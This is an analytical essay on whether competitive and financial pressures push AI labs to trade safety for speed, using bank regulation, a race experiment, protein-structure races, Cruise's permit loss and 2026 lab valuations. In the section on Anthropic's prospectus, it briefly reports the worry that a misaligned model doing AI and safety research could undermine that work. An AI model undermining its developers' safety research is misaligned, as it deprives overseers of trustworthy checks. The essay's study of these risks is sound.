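Banks run mostly on borrowed money, while labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have raised much of theirs by selling shares. If an expensive research project fails, a lab's shareholders bear most of the loss, so they have less reason than a bank's owners to make bets that lose money on average. But limited liability protects them from most of the cost of harm to the public. A high valuation also lets a lab raise more money by selling the same fraction of the company, much as a profitable core business helped UBS to borrow. Because the lab never has to repay that money, spending it on speed doesn't bring insolvency closer the way a bank's borrowing does.

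Supervisors watch banks closely, and a 1991 US law requires them to intervene earlier and more forcefully as a bank's capital ratio falls. The law also allows the deposit insurer to charge riskier banks more. Supervision may therefore explain some of the caution that researchers attribute to charter value. Nobody has an equivalent ratio for how dangerous an AI lab's models are, and the labs' promises in the White House accord are voluntary.

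Closer supervision wouldn't necessarily make labs less valuable. The small banks Bisetti studied lost value when the Federal Reserve supervised them less. But González's *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, which studied 251 banks in 36 countries, found that stricter regulatory restrictions lowered charter value and so gave banks more reason to take risks. If labs respond in the same way, outside inspection could give their owners more to lose, but rules that mainly reduce profits could weaken their reason to be careful.

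## Evidence from experiments, science and driverless cars

Rank matters less to banks, so data on them provide little evidence about how people behave when coming first is worth far more than coming second. Researchers have studied that situation more directly in a laboratory game and in science, where teams compete to publish first.

### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game in which pairs of people played rival technology companies. The researchers recruited players online between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 finished. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so an average race lasted about nine rounds. The player who had gone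 further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Each round also paid a small amount. Each player got 1 unit if they both chose Safe and 2 if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Players who won or tied, but not those who lost, could still lose everything in a "setback". The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair.

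The first four columns of figures below, calculated from these rules, give a player's expected earnings, in units, from an average race in which each player sticks to one choice. The last column shows how often the real players chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
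| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, a player earns more by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 per cent, a player limited to these two plans earns most by choosing the same one as the rival. Two players who always choose Unsafe are then stuck, because either would earn even less by switching to Safe alone. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same kind of trap.

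Real players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices, and the prize gave them a reason to. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always chooses Safe. Choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds wins the race by half a step and carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so it raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

The players chose Unsafe more than half the time even at the highest risk. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at a 90 per cent risk than at 60 per cent, but found no difference. They added the 10 per cent version later, and its players chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often, a barely statistically significant difference. But 69 per cent of those players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version, so something other than the risk may explain part of the gap.

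The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds of a player also choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. This doesn't prove that one choice caused the other, because both depended on earlier events in the race.

The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being a full step behind would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 per cent. This estimate is barely significant when the analysis allows for players' first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had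 failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to choose Unsafe. A loser couldn't suffer a setback, so these players risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless it helped them win. This is stronger than the laggard's incentive described earlier, and a real lab that is behind could still cause an accident.

Because the prize was 100 units in every race, the experiment can't show whether a larger prize makes people less careful. It shows only that many people take risks when the prize is most of what they can earn. The paper also reviews older experiments that are more relevant to that question. It reports that people in contests often take more risk when the contest is closer to winner-take-all or when their chance of winning is low, though the results vary with the details of the contest. Few of those experiments involved a repeated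 race in which the danger builds up.

The game also leaves out the shared hazard in the AI race models, because no player could ruin a rival. The £2 bonus was small, too. With a billion pounds at stake, a company's managers might take more care than these players did, or they might feel much greater pressure to win.

### Important research done in a hurry

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, whose careers depended on the outcome. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing crystals of a protein, passing X-rays through them and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Better crystals and a better fit both take time, and they decide when the result is good enough.

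They then deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. This makes the field unusual, because outsiders can measure the quality of a team's work separately from its importance.

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who spends longer on a project improves it but risks letting a competitor publish first. The first team to publish gets more credit than the second, which may still get some. A more valuable project makes her finish sooner, but only because it attracts more competitors and so raises her chance of being beaten. If that chance stayed the same, doubling the project's value wouldn't make her hurry, just as doubling both retained value and the prize left the company's choice unchanged. A wider gap in credit between first and second place also makes her hurry more.

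To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite a paper about it. They based these predictions only on facts available before the work began, such as the species the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Their main sample contained 20,434 structures, of which 16,215 came from university and industry teams.

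Among those teams, Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about four percentage points more likely to be in a race, against a base rate of about 6 per cent. Teams finished them two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that drop would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

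Lead scientists did worse work on their own more promising projects, by about half a standard deviation, which suggests that the drop in quality is not just due to careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins. The difference in time was no longer statistically significant in this comparison. Adjusting for the size of the protein, a reasonable guide to difficulty, reduced the estimated drop in quality by only about a tenth, so the drop does not seem to be mainly due to important proteins being harder to solve.

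The most persuasive comparison is with the other fifth of the structures, which came from publicly funded consortia. The consortia aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for the other teams. They therefore had much less reason to worry about a rival publishing first.

The consortia spent nearly two months longer on the most promising proteins than on the least promising, while the other teams spent less time on the most promising ones. Quality was lower for promising proteins in both groups, by about 0.26 standard deviations at the consortia and 0.65 elsewhere. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate, since the consortia may also have cared a little about being first.

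The consortia also worked on simpler proteins on average, and the scientists who joined them may have had different habits. Hill and Stein therefore ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields, randomly varying how competitive an imaginary project was. Scientists who believed the project was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Their answers about an imaginary project are weaker evidence than real behaviour, but they agree with it.

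Later teams repeated the work and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repetition has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. A poor structure was at worst a minor embarrassment for the scientists, who kept their jobs and most of their credit. They had a reason to hurry but lacked the fear of ruin that should restrain an AI lab at risk of a disaster. The study is therefore good evidence that competition leads people to skip checks when mistakes do them little harm, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if a mistake could ruin them.

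### What second place costs

The biologists hurried even though they would not have lost much by coming second. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the same archive to measure how much credit the losers of such races received. The archive hides a new structure for a few months until the team publishes. If two teams deposited the same structure before either could see the other's, they must have been racing, usually without knowing it. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

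The second team's paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winner's, which left it with 44 per cent of the two papers' total. Most of the loss came from publishing in a less prestigious journal. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the gap was only 4 per cent.

They also asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect.

| | Scientists' estimate | In the archive |
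|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rival publishing first after submission | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

The two estimates of lost citations imply different prize shares. If the winner's paper gets 100 citations, the second gets 79, so each team has a retained value of 79 and the prize is 21. With two teams, the prize share is 21/(21 + 2 × 79), or about 12 per cent. The scientists' own estimate gives a retained value of 41 and a prize of 59, so the prize share is 42 per cent. For evenly matched rivals, the reward for speed is proportional to the prize share, so scientists who believed the higher figure would have about three and a half times as much reason to hurry.

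They also greatly overestimated the chance of losing. Multiplying their estimate of that chance by the share of citations they thought they would lose gives an expected loss to a rival of about 16 per cent of their citations at this late stage, but the true figure was nearer 0.6 per cent.

Their fears were more reasonable than the table implies. Scientists who lost a race received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34 per cent fewer. The races in the archive were also close, with both teams nearly ready to publish. A team that is a year behind may lose more, because top journals rarely accept a paper if a rival has published the same result before the team submits it. The winner's share of the pair's citations also depended on reputation. It was 65 per cent when a well-known lab beat an obscure one, but only 46 per cent when an obscure lab beat a well-known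 one.

Even so, this was far from winner-take-all, and the scientists behaved as the model predicts for people who believe they will lose a lot by coming second. It is reasonable to infer that their exaggerated beliefs made them hurry, but nobody has checked whether the most pessimistic scientists also hurried the most. If AI labs overestimate the value of being first by as much as these scientists did, they will hurry too much even in a market where the runner-up can do well.

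Some journals now promise to consider a paper for a while after a rival has published the same result. Like the windfall clause for AI developers, these promises narrow the gap between winning and losing. They may work partly by correcting scientists' beliefs about how much they lose by publishing second, since scientists are more likely to notice a published promise than an average in a database.

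### Cruise and its permits

Unlike a biologist who rushes a structure, a robotaxi company that rushes can lose its permission to operate. General Motors (GM) put more than $10 billion into Cruise, its driverless-taxi business, between 2016 and 2024, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). Cruise was still losing money at the end of that period. Its value lay in future revenue, which GM had told investors in 2021 might reach $50 billion a year by 2030.

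In the summer of 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed driverless taxis to operate throughout San Francisco at any time of day, as IET's *General Motors announces exit strategy from its Cruise robotaxi business* recounts. A Cruise car then collided with a fire truck. On 2 October, a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of another Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

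Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the accident, according to a headline in AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024). The fine was one twenty-thousandth of what GM had invested, and would hardly matter to a company hoping for billions. Losing the permits was far more serious, because Cruise couldn't earn the profits it hoped for in California while it was off the road. As in the earlier example of the licensed lab, the threat of losing a permit can make a company careful even if it hasn't made any profit yet.

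The penalty also fell only on Cruise. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* reports that Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, was expanding into more cities when GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. A suspension that hits only the company at fault leaves the prize for the others, so it gives each company more reason to prevent its own accidents, and less reason to worry about its rivals' accidents, than a shared hazard would.

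The record doesn't establish that Cruise failed because it hurried and had an accident. GM announced its withdrawal fourteen months after the accident and gave other reasons: the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. It expected the change to save more than $1 billion a year. GM was also cutting back its plans for electric vehicles at around the same time, so it may have become less willing to fund expensive projects. A company that drops out because it has fallen too far behind would also fit the patent-race models, with or without an accident.

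Other American carmakers had also given up on robotaxis by then, leaving only Tesla, according to Mathews (2024) in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*. If most of them found the business too costly, GM might have left even without the injury to the woman in San Francisco.

It is also unclear whether the regulator was punishing Cruise for the accident or for not being open about it. If Cruise had been open, it might have kept its permits or got them back sooner. If so, the lesson for other companies would be to tell regulators the truth, which is useful but different from slowing down. The threat of suspension didn't prevent the accident, though Cruise might have taken greater risks without that threat.

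The comparison with Waymo doesn't show whether retained value made the difference either. Alphabet had its search business to protect, but GM also had a large car business to protect. Waymo may have had better technology, more cautious managers or better luck. A researcher would need many robotaxi companies with different amounts at stake to separate these explanations, and very few companies have carried passengers without a driver.

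## What investors in frontier AI labs are paying for

GM gave up on robotaxis before Cruise made a profit. Investors in frontier labs are mostly still waiting for profits too, with far more money at stake. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public and had to publish its accounts, so outsiders can now estimate how much of its value comes from its existing business. Estimating how much of the remaining value depends on beating other labs is much harder.

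### Valuations and revenues

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October (cover of *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, then settled on $83 on 18 November (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

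Press reports of Anthropic's value at its offering differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they count different shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives about $1.1 trillion for the shares that existed after the offering and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50 a share, or about $2 trillion fully diluted, but the price soon slipped.

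Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. By mid-August its shareholders were talking of $2 trillion, but expectations fell to around $1.3 trillion after its growth slowed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). About half of it came in the third quarter. By the end of October, revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, up $10 billion in a month, according to an amended filing cited in Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*.

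Anthropic is close to breaking even on its operations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, when the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing. Its net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes about $94 billion of that to an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. As investors valued Anthropic more highly, the notes became more valuable, which increased the reported loss.

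The figures for OpenAI are less certain. Fortune (2026) noted in June that its last completed funding round valued it at $852 billion. In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which investors had not necessarily accepted. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its revenue at nearly $70 billion a year, but other reports put it at about $50 billion, with $70 billion as a target for the end of the year. Anthropic's figures deserve more trust because shareholders can sue a company that misstates its accounts in a prospectus.

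### The existing business and growth value

A simple way to value the existing business is to assume it will earn the same profit for ever. If revenue is R, the profit margin is m and investors require a return of r, the business is worth mR/r. With revenue of $50 billion, a margin of 25 per cent and a required return of 12 per cent, that is about $104 billion. The rest of the valuation is growth value, which depends on profits the company doesn't yet earn.

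The table applies the same assumed margin and return to both labs, in billions of dollars.

| | Valuation | Annual revenue | Value of existing business | Share of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, lower revenue report | 1,400 | 50 | 104 | 7% |
| OpenAI, higher revenue report | 1,400 | 70 | 146 | 10% |
| Anthropic at the offer price | 1,500 | 81 | 169 | 11% |
| Anthropic at the first trade | 2,000 | 81 | 169 | 8% |

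The dispute over OpenAI's revenue hardly matters here. Even if the company could keep 40 per cent of the lower revenue figure as profit and investors required only an 8 per cent annual return, its existing business would be worth $250 billion, or 18 per cent of the valuation.

These estimates may well be too high. Anthropic's actual operating margin last quarter was minus 3 per cent. A lab could raise its margin by spending less on new models, but then it might lose its customers. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If OpenAI stopped developing models and its profits then halved every year, the $104 billion would shrink to about $20 billion. (The 80 per cent figure doesn't prove that customers would leave so quickly, because many of them probably switch to each new Claude model simply because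 it is there.)

Cash makes up about a seventh of Anthropic's value at the offer price, counting the $131.8 billion it had at the end of September and the roughly $85 billion it expected from selling shares. However, Observer reports that the company has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so most of the cash will probably go towards growth.

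Investors need very large growth. Suppose someone buys OpenAI at $1.4 trillion and it makes no profit for five years. To give a 12 per cent annual return, it must then be worth about $2.5 trillion. At a 25 per cent profit margin with no further growth, that requires revenue of about $1.2 trillion a year, at least 17 times its current revenue. If profits kept growing by 5 per cent a year after that, about $690 billion would be enough.

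Small changes in expectations about such a distant future have large effects on the share price. When Anthropic's shares rose from $83 to $111.50, its fully diluted value increased by about $500 billion, three times the estimated value of its existing business. Some of the rise may have occurred because companies often price new shares low so that they sell. But analysts' valuations differ by about as much. Morningstar valued a share at $92, while Melius Research expected it to reach $155 within two years, which is worth about $124 now at a 12 per cent annual return.

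### Growth value is not the prize

A growing market can enrich several companies at once, like the market for medical-scan software in the earlier example, so this growth value may not all be a prize for winning the AI race.

Suppose investors value each of three evenly matched labs at 1,000, including 100 for its existing business. They could arrive at that valuation whether they expect the labs to share the market equally, one to do much better than the others, or one to take almost everything. The last column uses Gan's formula with his baseline figures for contest sensitivity and discounting.

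| What investors expect | Winner's value | Each other lab's value | Prize share (π) | Reduction in hazard needed to justify a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 0.75% |
| One lab well ahead | 1,700 | 650 | 35% | 6% |
| Winner-take-all | 2,800 | 100 | 90% | 14.25% |

Each lab has a growth value of 900 in every row. With equal sharing, all of it is retained value, and a lab would delay for a fairly small improvement in safety. In the winner-take-all case, the improvement would have to be 19 times as large. A lab's valuation alone therefore can't show how large the prize is.

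The combined value of the labs also doesn't show whether investors expect a single winner. If investors thought that either Anthropic or OpenAI would end up with everything, with about even odds, they could still value one at $1.5 trillion and the other at $1.4 trillion, as long as they expected the winner to be worth about $2.9 trillion.

Investors' own words are ambiguous. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager whom Moran quotes, expects Anthropic to "garner a large slice of the opportunity". That seems to fit the middle row, but he didn't say how large a slice or how much he expected the others to get.

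### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus describes an industry where a lead is hard to keep. The company warned that the differences between advanced models "may narrow", and that it earns nearly all its revenue from AI, with no advertising business to fall back on. It depends for computing on Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which could favour their own competing models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

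Anthropic also told investors, in a document its lawyers had to approve, that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that don't adopt similar ones. This is the trade-off between safety and speed in the race models. But Anthropic also warned that its brand and business could suffer if it failed to manage safety, which is the charter value argument.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company warned that its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) could undermine that work. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also acknowledged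 that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place.

A disaster might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Limited liability would protect Anthropic's shareholders from paying the rest.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. An investor who took the higher figure literally would value a company at $1.5 trillion if it would otherwise be worth $2 trillion. Investors can therefore take the danger seriously and still value a lab very highly.

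According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that it won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. If he is right, Anthropic has told its shareholders that a very large prize is at stake. But this is his summary of a long legal document, and he also thinks that, to look like a normal business, the company understated how much it would give up for safety.

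Prospectuses are imperfect evidence of what managers believe. A company has reason to list every risk it can think of, because shareholders might sue over one it left out. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The warnings show that Anthropic's managers have considered these dangers, but not how likely they think each one is.

Anthropic's dispute with the American government is more informative, because the company's restraint put part of its business at risk, whereas a bank's caution protects its charter. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic now warns that the dispute could deter other customers too.

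### Reasons to expect a lasting lead

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose two labs each spend 30 on a new model and keep 60 per cent of their sales after paying to run it. A lab with sales of 100 has 30 left over, while a lab with sales of 40 loses 6. The larger lab can spend more on its next model, and that model may win it more customers.

Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) discusses the risk that such economies of scale will tip the market, meaning that a lead keeps growing until one company has most of the customers. Anthropic's commitments of $900.9 billion suggest that very few companies could join the competition now. But high costs can limit the number of labs to three or four without reducing it to one. Google can pay for its models out of advertising profits, and the smaller lab in the example can keep losing 6 for many years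 if investors think it will catch up. High valuations may therefore keep trailing labs in business and delay the tipping that some investors hope for.

A more unusual reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The figure is the company's own, and it measures code output rather than research progress. Anthropic also said that AI could not yet design and build its own successor and might never do so.

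If AI does reach that point, even a short lead could become much more valuable. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of a rival and both double their models' capability once a year. The leader's model is always about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If instead each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3), the leader's model is still about 1.2 times as capable after 12 months. After 21 months it is twice as capable, although the lab is still only three months ahead.

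The rival could shorten the gap by copying the leader's methods or using similar AI tools, and progress might not accelerate like this for long. Still, past changes in the lead are an imperfect guide to the future. A gap of three or four months has mattered little to customers so far, but it could matter a great deal if research became much faster.

### Reasons to expect a shared market

Leads have been short so far. The OECD has reported that a position at the frontier tends to last only a few months. According to Hürriyet Daily News, no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. The newspaper also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so customers have a fairly recent alternative that no frontier lab controls.

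AI prices have also fallen sharply. Morningstar estimates that the cost of having AI process a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97 per cent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. In July OpenAI cut the price of one of its main models by 80 per cent, which a company with a secure monopoly would have had little reason to do.

AI labs' profits may hold up even as prices fall, because customers may use much more AI as it gets cheaper, or move to a better model at the old price. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that total spending wouldn't shrink even after another 90 per cent price cut, as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. Falling prices hurt a lab that relies on an old model for income, but the lab with the newest model could still make large profits.

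Vercel runs a platform that passes software developers' requests to different models. Open models processed more than half the text on the platform in August, up from 13 per cent in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. It must therefore have charged almost twice as much per unit of text as the other suppliers on average, or more. Many developers evidently use a cheap model for some tasks and pay extra for Claude for others, so the market has room for several suppliers even though one gets most of the money.

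Network effects are weak too. Unlike a telephone, a chatbot mostly doesn't become more useful to one person when other people use it. A company that has built its software around one lab's model might find it expensive to switch, and a lab may learn something from its users, but neither has yet stopped customers from moving to newer models.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a rough patch in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 145 to 47 per cent, which took hundreds of billions off what people expected the company to be worth. But its revenue still rose by more than $5 billion in those three months, and growth was strong again in October. Relative quality clearly matters, but Anthropic did not lose its market by falling behind for a few months.

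On this evidence, the market today is closer to the middle row of the table than to winner-take-all. The best reason to expect a single winner is a change that hasn't happened yet. If investors see a one in five chance of winner-take-all and otherwise expect equal sharing, each lab is still worth 1,000 and the prize share is 18 per cent. That share is small compared with the 50 per cent in Gan's baseline, but all of it comes from an event that most of these investors would think unlikely.

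### A test using rivals' share prices

Share prices might show what investors expect. If they think one lab will take nearly all the profits, good news for that lab should lower the value of its rivals. If they expect a large shared market, good news for one lab should raise the others' value, because it suggests that customers want more AI.

Suppose investors expect the winner-take-all outcome in the table, and a new model raises one lab's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Each of the two rivals becomes 5 points less likely to win and loses 13.5 per cent of its value. But if the new model also raises investors' forecast of total AI profits by 10 per cent, the rivals lose only about 5 per cent. If it raises the forecast by 20 per cent, the rivals gain about 4 per cent, even though investors still expect only one winner.

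Researchers should therefore separate news about which lab is ahead, such as a test comparing their models, from news about how much customers want AI. They should also look at how far a lab's value falls, since a rival's success hurts a company in any competitive market. If the fall is about equal to the profits the lab will lose before it catches up with a rival's new model, investors expect the rival's lead to be brief. A fall 20 times as large would suggest that they expect it to last.

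The available evidence is thin. In June, Fortune described fierce competition to buy Anthropic's privately traded shares, while OpenAI's were reportedly less in demand. Investors may have seen one lab's success as the other's loss, or they may have preferred Anthropic's finances, which were reportedly stronger. Similarly, hopes for Anthropic's valuation fell in the autumn soon after OpenAI began seeking a much higher valuation, but AI shares also weakened before the offering.

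Anthropic's first day of trading is weak evidence the other way. According to The Tech Portal, the Nasdaq Composite index rose by as much as 1.9 per cent at the open, and NBC attributed the rise to relief in AI stocks over the debut. But most companies in the index are not frontier labs, and chip makers can profit whichever lab wins.

The test is even harder to apply to Google, which competes with Anthropic but also owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Good news for Claude could therefore raise the value of Google's parent company even if investors thought it was bad news for Gemini. A researcher would have to subtract the change in the stake's value before deciding whether Anthropic's success had helped or hurt Google's own AI business.

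## Whether high valuations push labs to go faster

Investors may not agree on whether AI will have a single winner, but their money could still hurry the labs. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A lab's valuation rests mostly on profits it has yet to earn.
2. The lab will earn those profits only if it stays at or near the front.
3. The people who set its pace have reason to protect the valuation.
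4. They expect delay to cost them more than an accident would.

The first is hardly in dispute, since Anthropic's existing business explains only about a tenth of its value. The other three are less certain.

### How much depends on staying in front

Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, argues that the companies publicly calling for a slowdown are the ones that most need to speed up to justify the money they have raised. It reports that Anthropic's banks were using revenue forecasts of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. In its view, the company can reach them only by releasing better models quickly. It also warns that cheap open models could take customers from whichever lab slows down first.

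The forecasts leave some room for delay. If Anthropic's annual revenue kept rising by $10 billion a month, as it did in October, it would go from $81 billion to $190 billion in about eleven months, before 2028 begins. Anthropic could therefore be delayed by a few months and still meet the forecast, if customers kept buying more in the meantime. They might not, because they have tended to move to the newest models.

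Anthropic made a much bolder claim when it was small. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document it had obtained, in which the company said it expected whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. If so, a few months could decide which companies stay ahead.

The claim has not come true so far. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as closely matched ever since Claude first appeared, and open models are only about four months behind. The claim was about the generations of models after 2026, so it could still prove right, but there is little sign of it in the present market.

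A fundraising document is also a sales pitch, and investors are more likely to pay if they think they will soon be too late. The document is more useful as evidence of timing. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts the company's value at around $4 billion when it first published its safety policy in 2023, the same year as the fundraising document. So Anthropic was describing AI as a race with a deadline long before anyone valued the company at a trillion dollars.

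### The next funding round

A lab that spends more than it earns has to keep investors willing to buy its shares. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

OpenAI is not desperate for money, though. The $122 billion it raised in March would cover losses of that size for about eleven quarters, if all of it arrived in cash. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that the money "gives us flexibility", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

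A lower valuation also does fairly little damage. To raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, OpenAI would have to sell about 2 per cent of itself. At March's valuation of $852 billion, it would have to sell about 3.5 per cent. Its owners would dislike the difference but could easily accept it. It would be worse for them if investors lost interest altogether, which might happen to a lab that seemed to be falling behind.

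### Computing contracts

Labs also commit to buying computing power years in advance. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists a commitment of at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and one of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, running into 2029. Once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or 46 per cent of what Anthropic was earning at the end of October.

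Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to about $900 billion, probably because they count different agreements. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for the lower figure and adds that Anthropic can't cancel most of the contracts.

Such contracts can make a lab hurry even if its managers ignore the share price. Suppose each of three labs will be worth 100 if it gets ahead and 50 if it doesn't, before paying for computing. Retained value and the prize are both 50, so the prize share is 25 per cent. If each lab has already promised to spend 40 on computing, whatever happens, the winner is left with 60 and the others with 10. The prize is still 50, but retained value falls to 10 and the prize share rises to 62.5 per cent. With Gan's baseline figures, the cut in hazard that would justify a month's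 delay rises from 4.5 to about 10 per cent.

A lab that pauses training can still use its chips to serve customers. Anthropic, for example, was so short of computing power in the third quarter that it bought more. The contracts hurt a lab financially if it sells less, but a short training pause may not reduce sales.

### Shares and votes

Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They have kept nearly all of their shares. Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares (Anthropic, 2026), which WGCU attributes to the founders, for about $2 billion at $83 each. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would reduce the value of the founders' stake by about $15 billion.

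It is hard to know how much they would mind. Dropping from $20 billion to $18 billion barely changes what a person can buy. Ordinary employees probably care more about the share price, since they may be counting on their shares to buy a house, and managers need to keep those employees. OpenAI paid its staff $2.6 billion in shares in the third quarter. If the shares halved in value, it would have to hand out twice as many or risk losing people to a rival whose shares were rising.

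Staff can also push labs to slow down, because a lab that looks reckless could lose the people it most wants to keep. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused both labs of acting irresponsibly. According to Exame, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes teams inside the labs that keep asking themselves whether they should stop.

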